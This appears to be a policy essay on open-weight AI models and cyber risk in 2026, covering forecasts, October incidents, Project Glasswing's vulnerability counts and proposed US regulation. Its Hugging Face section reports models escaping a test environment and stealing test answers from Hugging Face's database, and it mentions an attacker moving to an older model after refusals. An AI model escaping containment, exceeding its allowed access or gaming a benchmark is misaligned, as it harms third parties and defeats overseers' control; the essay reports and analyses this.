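Agents can raise the success rate of attacks by building exploits, but many attackers never needed one. Burg (2026) wrote in *Today's Cyber Risk Is the Industrialization of Known Weaknesses*, an article for the consultancy Kroll, that weak logins, badly configured systems and gullible staff already let attackers in. If that is right, GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits matters less than agents' ability to keep checking for thousands of ordinary mistakes.

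The share of successful attacks that disrupt something important may be the hardest factor for a cheap agent to raise. After getting into power companies, the attackers in Ukraine spent months learning how to cause a blackout that lasted hours. An agent could do some of that learning. But AISI's ranges tested whether a model could take over a network, and success at that is weak evidence that it could keep a service down while engineers were repairing it.

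Multiplying the factors gives an average, which doesn't show how disruptions cluster. If forty hospitals lost their records on the same morning, it would be a national emergency, whereas forty outages spread over a year would look like ordinary bad luck. Such clusters happen when many organisations run the same flawed software, as NotPetya's victims did, so a single exploit for widely used software could cause more disruption than a thousand separate break-ins.

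### What people forecast in 2026

Many of the year's warnings were more cautious than the debate about them suggests. Lambert collected three from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, its programme to give selected defenders the model first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Exec Tells People to Expect Routine AI-Driven Cyberattacks* (2026) reports the view of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Cirrone (2026) describes a joint letter in *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*.

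| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | How strong it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Such abilities will soon spread, and the fallout "could be severe" | Confident about the spread, tentative about the harm |
| 9 April | Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI | Mythos would give attackers unknown flaws in nearly all software, and "It would be chaos" | Confident, if attackers had the model |
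| 10 April | Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast | "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos | Confident, on the same condition |
| 17 August | Greg Brockman | Open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape" | Called likely, with no measure of harm |
| 23 August | Chris Lehane | People should prepare for routine AI-related attacks | About how often attacks happen, not how bad they are |
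| 27 August | OpenAI and more than 100 companies | Attacks will become more advanced and harder to stop | Within months, with no measure of harm |

Wiblin made the strongest claim about harm. Lehane's forecast would come true if small attacks became an everyday nuisance, even if no important service ever stopped. Government agencies took a position closer to Brockman's. Uren (2026) reported in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats.

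The boldest dated forecast came from a small conference in October. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many attendees predicted AI would make the internet severely hostile within six to twelve months. Several urged personal preparations in case power, water, supplies or the internet failed. Mowshowitz recommended basic precautions as cheap insurance but advised against panicking or cancelling travel plans.

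Some security specialists think poorly of warnings like these. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) criticised how people had presented a British minister's remarks about Russian attacks. It argued that exaggerated talk of vulnerability helps Russia by eroding trust in a country's infrastructure. That argument doesn't show that any particular forecast is wrong.

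Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models, so they have a commercial interest in warnings about open-weight ones. Nvidia has a large interest on the other side because it sells the chips that all these models run on. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Supporters of open models also have a political motive, to stop a few companies from controlling the technology. Wiblin's and Mowshowitz's financial interests are less obvious, but both have warned publicly about AI, and their reputations depend partly on being right.

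### Lambert's "fine" and its revision

Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has debated the risks of open models for years. An April article in the newsletter, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, took this risk more seriously than its title suggests. It described the weakness of the world's computer systems as a far more tangible danger than earlier worries about open models, such as help with biological weapons. The size of the danger would depend partly on what it took to build and run a model as capable as Mythos.

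In early October, Lambert went further and argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet little seemed to have changed. Lambert still expected a clear increase in incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. Brockman, who had also used the word "accelerate", could have agreed with much of this.

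Lambert also wrote that opponents of open weights were in effect predicting unprecedented harm from crippled infrastructure. Wiblin's "disaster" comes close to that prediction, but Anthropic said only that the fallout could be severe. Lambert later acknowledged the criticism that AI safety researchers had never promised a true disaster, and replied that how the public and the government hear such warnings also matters.

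GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what attackers could have done with Mythos in April. By the time its weights came out in August, defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview and, according to Fasano and colleagues, had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Attackers who got a similar model in August therefore faced somewhat better-prepared defenders. A quiet September could mean that an open-weight Mythos would have been fairly harmless even without this head start, or that the head start prevented harm. It doesn't refute Wiblin or Mowshowitz, whose April forecasts were about attackers having Mythos itself.

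On 30 October, after a flood of serious vulnerabilities, Lambert partly revised the claim. Lambert, who admitted to not being a security expert, still largely stood by it but was now nervous about it. Lambert thought "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software, and that people who had calmly predicted a period of instability deserved more credit. Lambert distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down. Up to that date, there had been no clear case of the second.

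Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a different reason to doubt that the threat justifies action in advance. It accepts that criminals with open-weight models might cause billions of dollars in damage, but contrasts them with a superintelligent AI, which would hide its plans until it was ready to take over. Criminals do visible harm sooner, so society can respond once the harm appears. But nobody can withdraw weights that are already public, so a late response could restrict only future models or the ways people use existing ones. These limits matter far more if the first big attack is the worst one than if the damage grows gradually.

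### Black October

Most of the evidence since August comes from a few weeks in October, which people online named "Black October".

| Event | What stopped working | Did the attackers use AI? | Did they use an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, October | Many websites, often because their owners shut them | Not shown | Not shown |
| GitLab flaw, October | Alpine Linux had to rebuild a server | Not shown | Not shown |
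| Binance theft, October | Deposits and withdrawals | Not shown | Not shown |
| Cairn campaign, September and October | Nothing important, as far as anyone has reported | Yes | Probably |
| Payment processor breaches, November | Nothing important, as far as anyone has reported | Yes | Unclear |

October's two critical PHP flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take control of the computer that a website runs on. About 70% of websites use PHP. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, reports that two security teams found the flaws using closed models. One team was from Calif, working in an OpenAI programme, and the other was from Google-owned Wiz. Auditors had noticed one of the flaws in 2024, but the PHP developers didn't fix it because nobody could work out how to exploit it.

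*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers began trying to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix came out. Ezra and Zhang gave a much shorter lead of 12 hours for attempts on Amazon's decoy servers. Mass activity followed soon after the fix was released. It is unclear how the first attackers learned of the flaws. The security company Chainguard heard only that something was wrong with PHP and found the same problem that night by giving a leading AI model a very simple request. An attacker who heard the same rumour could have done this too, but Chainguard's success doesn't show that anybody did.

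The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, blamed human mistakes for disrupting its plans. It said Calif had leaked a video of the exploit and Chainguard had published fixes six hours early. Silcock's list of that week's security problems also includes Linux vulnerabilities that someone posted in the wrong group chat. Cheap agents make such mistakes more dangerous because attackers need less time and skill to exploit a leak.

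Many websites went down. *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026) reports that 32 British government services went offline, mostly because officials took them down while installing the fix. The forum 4chan stopped accepting posts until it could update. The Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages, saw attacks, went offline and was back within a day. Its staff used Claude to write fixes for its old versions of PHP.

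These shutdowns cause disruption in a way that the four factors leave out. A service can go down without a successful attack if its owner believes one is imminent and switches it off. Both open-weight and closed models have made it faster to turn news of a flaw into an exploit, which strengthens the case for switching off first. Such outages are usually short, because the owner chooses when to end them and nothing has been destroyed.

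The PHP2Shell flaw was serious, but the damage was limited. Dowling reports that PHP2Shell worked against the latest standard versions of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three popular programs for running websites. Some sceptics still thought the alarm was exaggerated, and Silcock mentions the argument that language models invent "exploits" that work only under unrealistic conditions. The notes to *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast with Florian Brand released on 25 October, link to an update saying that the PHP flaw "hasn't caused a disaster yet".

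In the same week, a power problem at one Google Cloud site in London took down 38 services and disrupted Lloyds, HSBC, Revolut and Royal Mail, according to Dowling. No attacker was involved, so a count of outages in October 2026 meant as evidence about AI would have to exclude this one, even though it may have affected more people's daily lives than PHP2Shell did.

The flaw in GitLab, a program for storing and managing code, had the highest possible severity rating. It had been there since 2014 and let anyone run code on an unprotected server without logging in. *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers used it against Alpine Linux, a version of the Linux operating system. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) calls it only an attempt, but the Alpine Linux project rebuilt the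 server. The project also found that updating GitLab had not fixed the problem, because the flaw remained in another program that GitLab used.

Hackers had already started exploiting a different critical GitLab flaw in August, shortly after it became public, as Arghire (2026) reported on the 20th in *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*. Zhipu had not yet published GLM-5.3's weights, so that model's release can't explain the speed of the August attacks. But other open-weight models were already available, as were attackers' older methods.

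Incident responders, the people who investigate and repair break-ins, were also under pressure, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Lambert cites. Lambert interprets this as the system working, which is reasonable if the responders were mostly installing fixes before attackers arrived. But a busy team has less time for a real emergency, so a hospital hacked in a month like October might stay offline longer than it would after the same attack in a quiet month.

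### The Binance theft

On 29 October thieves began stealing cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. *Binance Hack* (Stone, 2026) reports that the company said the breach affected about $6.3 billion, more than any other reported theft. Binance paused withdrawals and said the next day that it expected to resume them within about 45 hours. Other companies helped it freeze about $3 billion, and it promised to cover its users' losses.

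Binance at first suspected that the thieves had compromised an engineer's laptop, then reported "additional points of breach". Researchers linked the theft to North Korea, but Binance had not confirmed who was responsible when IBTimes UK's *'User Funds Are Safe!'* (2026) reported it on 30 October. If the researchers were right, the thieves had the resources of a state, so the case shows little about what an individual can do with an open-weight model. Binance's early statements also didn't mention AI. Lambert adds that cryptocurrency companies have suffered large thefts for years, which makes such thefts poor evidence of a new trend.

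The Binance theft does show how much the choice of target matters. Whoever carried it out needed only one victim, while the Cairn operator may have made no money from most of the campaign's breaches. If skilled groups use agents to prepare attacks on a few valuable targets, the damage would rise a great deal even though the number of break-ins would hardly change.

### What incident counts can and can't show

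The number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities is growing fast. Lambert describes the rise as exponential and expects it to take a long time to level off. Each disclosure raises the risk of attack until users install the fix and lowers it afterwards, so a steep rise in disclosures doesn't necessarily mean more attacks. It could mean that defenders are fixing decades of old mistakes, that attackers have far more to work with, or both.

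Counts of break-ins would be better evidence, but a new kind of attack can be hard to see in them. The Cairn campaign breached roughly five companies a day, while Astral Codex Ten notes that hundreds of people get hacked every day. These figures count different things, company websites and personal accounts, but they suggest that even a large campaign might add only a small percentage to the total. Better reporting or a change in how police record crime could easily produce a rise of the same size.

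The most useful figure for this dispute would be how many hours attacks made hospitals, payment systems, utilities and public offices unavailable, compared with earlier years. It would exclude the thousands of small breaches that each inconvenience one shop. However, it would not separate state operations from the work of individuals, or attackers who used AI from those who did not. That would require investigations of particular cases, like those by Gambit and NorForge.

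### Why a few quiet months prove little

When Lambert made the original claim, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for little more than a month. Suppose that attackers with such models would cause six large outages a year, which most people would call a serious problem. If the outages happen independently and at a steady average rate of λ a month, the chance of seeing none in *t* months is

e^(−λ*t*)

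If large outages occur at an average rate (λ) of 0.5 a month, the chance of having none is 61% in the first month, 22% over three months and about 0.2% over a year. One month without a large outage is therefore consistent with both Lambert's view and a forecast of frequent large outages. Three months without one would be mild evidence against that forecast, and a year would be strong evidence.

The rate may also start low and rise, because criminals need time to set up a new model, find or write a harness, and learn what works. If it rose steadily from zero to 0.5 a month over six months, the chance of a quiet first three months would be 69%. Intruders may also be holding access for later use, as the Cairn operator seemed to plan.

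Delays can't explain a lack of harm forever, though. Attackers turned Mirai's code against Dyn within three weeks of its publication, and agents exploited the print-management flaws within four days of their disclosure. Attackers with few resources can quickly adopt new tools that are easy to use. If GLM-5.3 made large outages easy for amateurs, somebody would probably have caused one by the spring of 2027.

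If defenders work hard and nothing terrible happens, it is hard to tell whether the danger was small or the work was effective. Mowshowitz compares PHP2Shell with the year 2000 computer problem, which caused little trouble partly because programmers had spent years fixing it beforehand. One way to check is to look at organisations that did not update. Arghire reports that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. If most of these are still untouched by attackers months later, attackers were probably less of a threat than people feared in October.

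A bad month also proves little. Disclosures cluster when several teams use new models to search the same old programs, and October's most serious flaws were found largely because defenders were looking for them. Journalists and researchers also began watching for AI-related attacks after the first few made news, so they would have reported more of them even if attackers had done nothing new.

### What would count against each view

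The forecast of a severely hostile internet within six to twelve months can be checked between April and October 2027. It would look wrong if attacks had caused no more downtime in essential services than in earlier years, even though investigators kept finding criminals who used capable agents. But if hardly any attackers had adopted the agents, a calm year would show only that adoption was slow.

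A few long outages at hospitals, banks or utilities would count heavily against Lambert's view if investigators traced them to individuals or small groups who couldn't have caused them before. A gradual rise in card theft would not, since Lambert expected more incidents. The distinction between acceleration and a sudden jump is vague because Lambert gave no number for it. Lambert could fairly call a doubling of serious outages over two years an acceleration, but a tenfold rise in three months would be much harder to describe that way.

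A wave of outages caused by AI agents would not by itself show that publishing weights was the mistake. The attackers might have used a closed model, through stolen accounts or a jailbreak that its developer was slow to fix. The case against open weights would be strongest if investigators found private copies on attackers' machines and evidence that closed services had refused the same work. Gambit's operator fit only part of this pattern, turning to an older Claude model after refusals but never running a model privately.

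## What defenders, developers and governments can do

Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published, so limiting the harm depends on other measures. Defenders can fix the systems that agents attack, often with help from the same models. Developers can test, delay or weaken a model before publishing it, and governments can regulate releases, chips and hosting companies. Only better defences do much against a copy that a criminal has already downloaded, but defenders are finding flaws far faster than they fix them.

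### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 entered through the systems that process users' datasets. It collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An AI system that sorts security alerts helped the company notice the attack. Staff then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions.

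The company's staff first sent the attack records to closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and could equally have come from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. This also kept the records, and the credentials in them, inside the company.

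On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models find and exploit vulnerabilities. Hugging Face had thought the attacker might have used a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight model, but no criminal was involved. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual filters to test the limits of what they could do. The models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might store the test's answers, and took them from its database. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

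Supporters of open models were already citing the episode before OpenAI came forward. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the abilities attackers already have. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's head of AI policy, concluded that American developers should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face's written advice was narrower, recommending that defenders have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack. The company added that this was "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models.

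GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it ran privately and did not refuse its requests. The developer of a closed model can reduce refusals by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer safeguards, and OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme of this kind. If Hugging Face had joined one earlier, the provider might not have blocked its requests, but Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive records to an outsider.

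The attack shows that keeping weights private doesn't guarantee control, since OpenAI's models got out of a test run by OpenAI itself. But OpenAI could then deactivate the research model, encrypt it and restrict access, which would have achieved little if other people had held copies. No open-weight model took part in the attack, so the case can't settle whether open weights help defenders more than attackers.

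### Saxe's case for wide access

Saxe (2026) made a more general case in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* on 1 July, two weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure. Saxe begins with the point that an attacker can use models to search a program for flaws, but so can its maker, who can fix them before release. Saxe concludes that the outcome depends on who adopts the models faster and uses them better. This seems right for new software, but for software already in use, a fix protects only the people who install it.

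Saxe then argues that defenders have more people and chips than attackers, and control the systems under attack. Those advantages are real, but defenders can't easily share them. A bank's chips don't protect a clinic, and an attacker who tries 1,200 shops only needs to break into the weakest ones.

The next premise is that defenders have more to gain from better tools than attackers do. According to Saxe, a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants, so better tools add little to its power, while defenders are losing and have every reason to adopt them. However, this describes attackers who were already strong, not the individuals and small groups whom open-weight agents help most. Defenders also don't always adopt protections when they have good reason to. Change Healthcare's remote-access page still had no second login step long after that had become a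 standard and cheap precaution.

Saxe also expects attackers to avoid closed models, where specialised teams watch for them, and to use open-weight models with the safety training removed. Limits on closed models would then mostly hurt honest users. The operator Gambit Security discovered only partly fits this prediction, because they also relied on Claude, a closed model.

In arguing for stronger American open-weight models, Saxe concedes that they would help some attackers, but considers it much worse if most companies in democracies let models under Chinese control run commands on their servers. The second risk comes from who trains the models, and reducing it would not weaken criminals. Saxe gives no example of a Chinese open-weight model acting against its user.

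Saxe's last two premises are that nobody can stop these abilities from spreading, because the United States and China would have to cooperate, and that the predicted crisis had not arrived. Saxe wrote before GLM-5.3 and the attacks on online shops, but no outage since then has clearly been caused by an open-weight agent.

Saxe advises organisations to close exposed administration pages, require a second login step, update old software, remove unnecessary permissions, divide their networks and repair their logging. This advice is the least controversial part of Saxe's argument. The measures also work against human attackers, so they would be worth the money even if agents turned out to be a minor threat.

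### Project Glasswing's 10,000 flaws

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a good test of how much defenders can do with a head start, because it gave one to a selected group. In the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), but Anthropic gave no total for how many they had fixed. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

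Anthropic has published totals for fixes only for a separate scan of open-source software.

| | Found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' own software, high or critical, May 2026 | More than 10,000 | Partners own the software | No total published |
| Open-source scan, high or critical, May 2026 | 6,202 by the model's estimate | 530 | 75 (14%) |
| Open-source scan, all severities, November 2026 | 37,966 candidates | 5,087 | 629 (12%) |

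The November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). At both dates, most reports had not led to a known fix. The two percentages cover different severities, so they don't show that fixing has slowed. In May, Anthropic offered three explanations: many maintainers were still within the usual 90 days, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and others were overloaded. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

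By November, the 90-day period could explain less of the shortfall, although some reports were only days old. The total also includes 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an outside check, some of which may be wrong. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched only if the fix came after the report. The security company VulnCheck found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. If someone else can find a flaw while its report is waiting, an attacker may be able to as well.

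A volunteer who maintains a project alone can easily fall behind on reported flaws. The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of 7.5 each, and Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. At that rate, a maintainer who handled 7.5 of them one after another would need roughly 15 weeks, which is longer than the 90 days before details normally become public. Larger projects can work on several at once, and minor flaws may take less time.

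Outsiders can't check the partners' 10,000 findings, because Anthropic is withholding details until users have the fixes. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found the small number of fixes odd and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust its data. Reviewers checked some of the open-source findings and confirmed 91% of those as real, but only 62% as high or critical. If the same 62% applied to the partners' findings, about 6,200 of the 10,000 would still be high or critical.

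Companies can patch vulnerabilities faster when they own the code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to companies repairing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers. This supports Saxe's claim about defenders who control their software, at least when they also have staff to do the repairs.

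### Organisations without security staff

A dental practice or small shop rarely writes its own software, so it benefits from Glasswing only when a supplier fixes a flaw and somebody installs the update. It could not easily copy Hugging Face's response either, because it could not afford a server to run GLM-5.2. Paying a host to run the model would be cheaper, but the business would have to send its records to that host.

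Some companies offer free help. Zhipu lets maintainers of open-source projects scan their code with a GLM model, according to Axios. Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mozilla and other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July to share open tools (Tech Policy Press, 2026). But scanning mostly helps people who write software. A practice with a weak password and an old router needs someone to replace both, and its internet provider or software supplier is probably better placed to do that than an AI company.

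The argument for wide access may therefore be weakest for small organisations. Even if defenders as a whole gain more than attackers, large companies could get most of the benefit while attackers shift to everyone else.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3, and staged releases

A developer can give defenders a head start by delaying the release of a model's weights. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and let security partners use the model in the meantime. But fixing one serious flaw from Anthropic's scan took two weeks on average, and Firefox fixes typically took 19 days to go out in an update. The partners could find many flaws in two weeks, but most of the fixes would not have reached users by then. Axios reported that Zhipu, in announcing the delay, acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after their release.

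*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the American company Thinking Machines Lab, proposes releasing models gradually. A developer would start by offering monitored access, customised versions that run on its own servers, and access for vetted defenders. It would widen access only when the evidence supports the next step. A model that is too dangerous to publish today might be safe enough later, once software makers have fixed the flaws it can find.

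Thinking Machines Lab recently published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It tested them itself, had four outside organisations look for dangers, and trained the models further to see how dangerous they could become. It concluded that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The weakness of that comparison is that the standard loosens whenever another developer publishes a more dangerous model. After GLM-5.3, a new model could be very good at building exploits and still add little risk by this standard. The company accepts that passing such a comparison isn't sufficient, and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

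A developer that stages its release loses customers and publicity while competitors publish. A laboratory that waits six months may give defenders no extra time if another releases an equally capable model in the second month.

### Whether removed knowledge stays removed

If developers could leave dangerous knowledge out of a model permanently, every downloaded copy would be safer. Thinking Machines Lab is studying this but calls it an open research question.

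The most encouraging evidence comes from a 2025 study in which researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, and AISI trained small models on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. Further training on up to 300 million tokens largely failed to teach the models the missing knowledge. However, they could still use such information when it was supplied in a prompt, and an agent with web access can often find what it needs.

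Hacking skill is probably harder to remove from a model than facts about biological viruses, because it overlaps with programming. A model that can work out why a payment page crashes has much of what it needs to cause a crash. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training set, and the model still did well on AISI's cyber ranges.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether further training restores whatever Moonshot removed. A fairly simple test would be to train a copy of the model on hacking exercises, measure it again and report the cost.

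### Anthropic's position on open weights

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded with a statement of the company's position that opposed such a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good and pointed out that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models.

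Amodei proposed three other measures for the United States: ending sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei also doubted Saxe's central claim, writing that broad access seemed at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and wanted testing to determine which it favors.

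Chip controls and action against distillation would weaken or delay foreign developers' next models, but wouldn't change models that are already public. Some chips also get past the controls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that at hearings in early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips reaching China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang denied knowing about it.

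Mandatory testing could prevent the release of a dangerous model, but only if somebody can block models that fail. Amodei did not specify what should happen to those models. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global, so China would have to agree, but he thought limited cooperation might be possible because biological weapons threaten China too. An agreement on hacking seems less likely, since the US and China both use cyberattacks.

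The London law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but warned that restricting access may favour large AI companies, of which Anthropic is one. It also doubted that restrictions would keep advanced abilities from sophisticated actors. That leaves open whether restrictions could delay a less capable attacker, which matters more for individuals and small groups.

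### Export controls

The US government has already used export controls on closed models. In June, the Commerce Department required a licence to provide Anthropic's best models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it took the models offline for everyone (Khawam, 2026). An order like that can't work on published weights, but Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* argues that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints.

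Chips are one possible chokepoint and hosting companies are another. According to Lawfare, the legal website that published Khawam's article, ideas in the American debate include making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and the Treasury secretary has said sanctions are "on the table". Hosting rules could limit the use of GLM-5.3 even after its release. If American hosts dropped the model, a criminal without a powerful server would have to use a foreign host, a stolen account or a smaller model.

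Applying export controls to American open-weight releases would have much greater drawbacks. The policy journal Just Security notes that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

### Bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress is discussing three major bills or drafts on advanced AI. Hashim and colleagues' comparison notes that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table adds three narrower bills, described by Biometric Update, the law firm Steptoe (2026) and Tech Policy Press.

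| Proposal | What it would do | Difficulty with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Put government evaluators inside AI companies | Evaluators can't enter a company in Beijing without China's consent |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before release | A developer abroad can publish without it |
| FRONTIER Act | Rely on independent auditors, without binding federal safety standards | Auditors also need the developer's cooperation |
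| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Ban release, including open release, unless the developer joins government tests | Hard to enforce against a developer abroad |
| S.321 (2025) | Ban imports of AI developed in China | Criminals can download weights anyway |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems | No developer can do this to copies on other people's machines |

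The three major proposals could affect American developers of open-weight models before release. It is less clear how they would treat a Chinese developer or an American company that hosts its model. Blocking a release in the United States might keep a model off American websites, but people could still download it from foreign ones. None of the six proposals could remove a copy from a private computer.

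The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face looks like the kind of harm this provision is meant to cover. A criminal using GLM-5.3 to attack a shop is a different case, because the attack is intended. Even if the provision applied, the victim would have trouble collecting damages from Zhipu in an American court.

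Timing is another problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. If Congress passed it in December 2026, the main rules would start in mid-2028. Britain's cybersecurity agency expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones before then, in 2027. Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

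### The costs of restriction

Supporters of open models say that restrictions would hurt many people who have nothing to do with hacking. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build their own leading models, and many don't want to depend on expensive closed ones. Just Security expects them to use open models regardless, so shutting down American releases would push them towards Chinese ones. Thinking Machines Lab says that without strong open models, knowledge of how to train and run AI could be concentrated in a few laboratories. Mishcon de Reya says that work with confidential data and authorised security testing may require a private model.

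These objections apply more strongly to broad bans and identity checks than to tests for only the most capable models, since a university that wants to summarise documents can use a less capable model that no regulator would block. An article in Tech Policy Press calls bans on open models "a terrible idea" but also rejects exempting them from duties to reduce risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) likewise argues against treating the choice as simply open or closed.

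Models like GLM-5.3 are the hard cases because their skill at finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Blocking such a model would immediately take it from honest security teams, while criminals might get another in a few months. Publishing it makes the risk permanent. The better choice depends largely on how quickly defenders would use the months gained by blocking it. Only a small share of reported flaws have known fixes, which suggests that many defenders would use that time slowly.

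### What each measure can change after release

| Measure | Reaches foreign developers? | Reaches hosting companies? | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay or staged release | Only if they choose it | Only before the weights are public | None |
| Removing abilities in training | Only if they choose it | Yes, they receive the weaker model | None on older models; people may be able to retrain newer ones |
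| Tests or approval before release | Only with their government's cooperation | Possibly, if the law covers hosts | None |
| Chip controls | Yes, by slowing future models | Those that need restricted chips | Little, though large models still need hardware |
| Rules for hosts | No | Yes, within the country's borders | Makes large models harder to use without owning a server |
| Fixing software and logins | Not needed | Not needed | Makes every copy less useful to attackers |

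Once a model has been released, hosting companies are the most promising target for regulation, because people who want to run the largest models mostly have to rent computing power. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, also says that firms providing access to models are well placed to act. Hosts could do more, since none of those that Epoch AI used stopped GLM-5.3 from attacking Firefox.

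But a host that blocks everything resembling an attack would repeat the mistake that hindered Hugging Face. It would need a quick way to verify defenders, ideally before an emergency. Even then, the rules would stop some attackers and only make attacks harder for others.

Developers can fix a software flaw without knowing who has a model, where it runs or who made it, and the fix works equally well against an agent on GLM-5.3, an agent on a stolen Claude account and a human hacker. On 2 November, Anthropic knew of no fix for 4,458 of the flaws it had reported, so paying open-source maintainers to fix more flaws would probably help more than sending them more reports.
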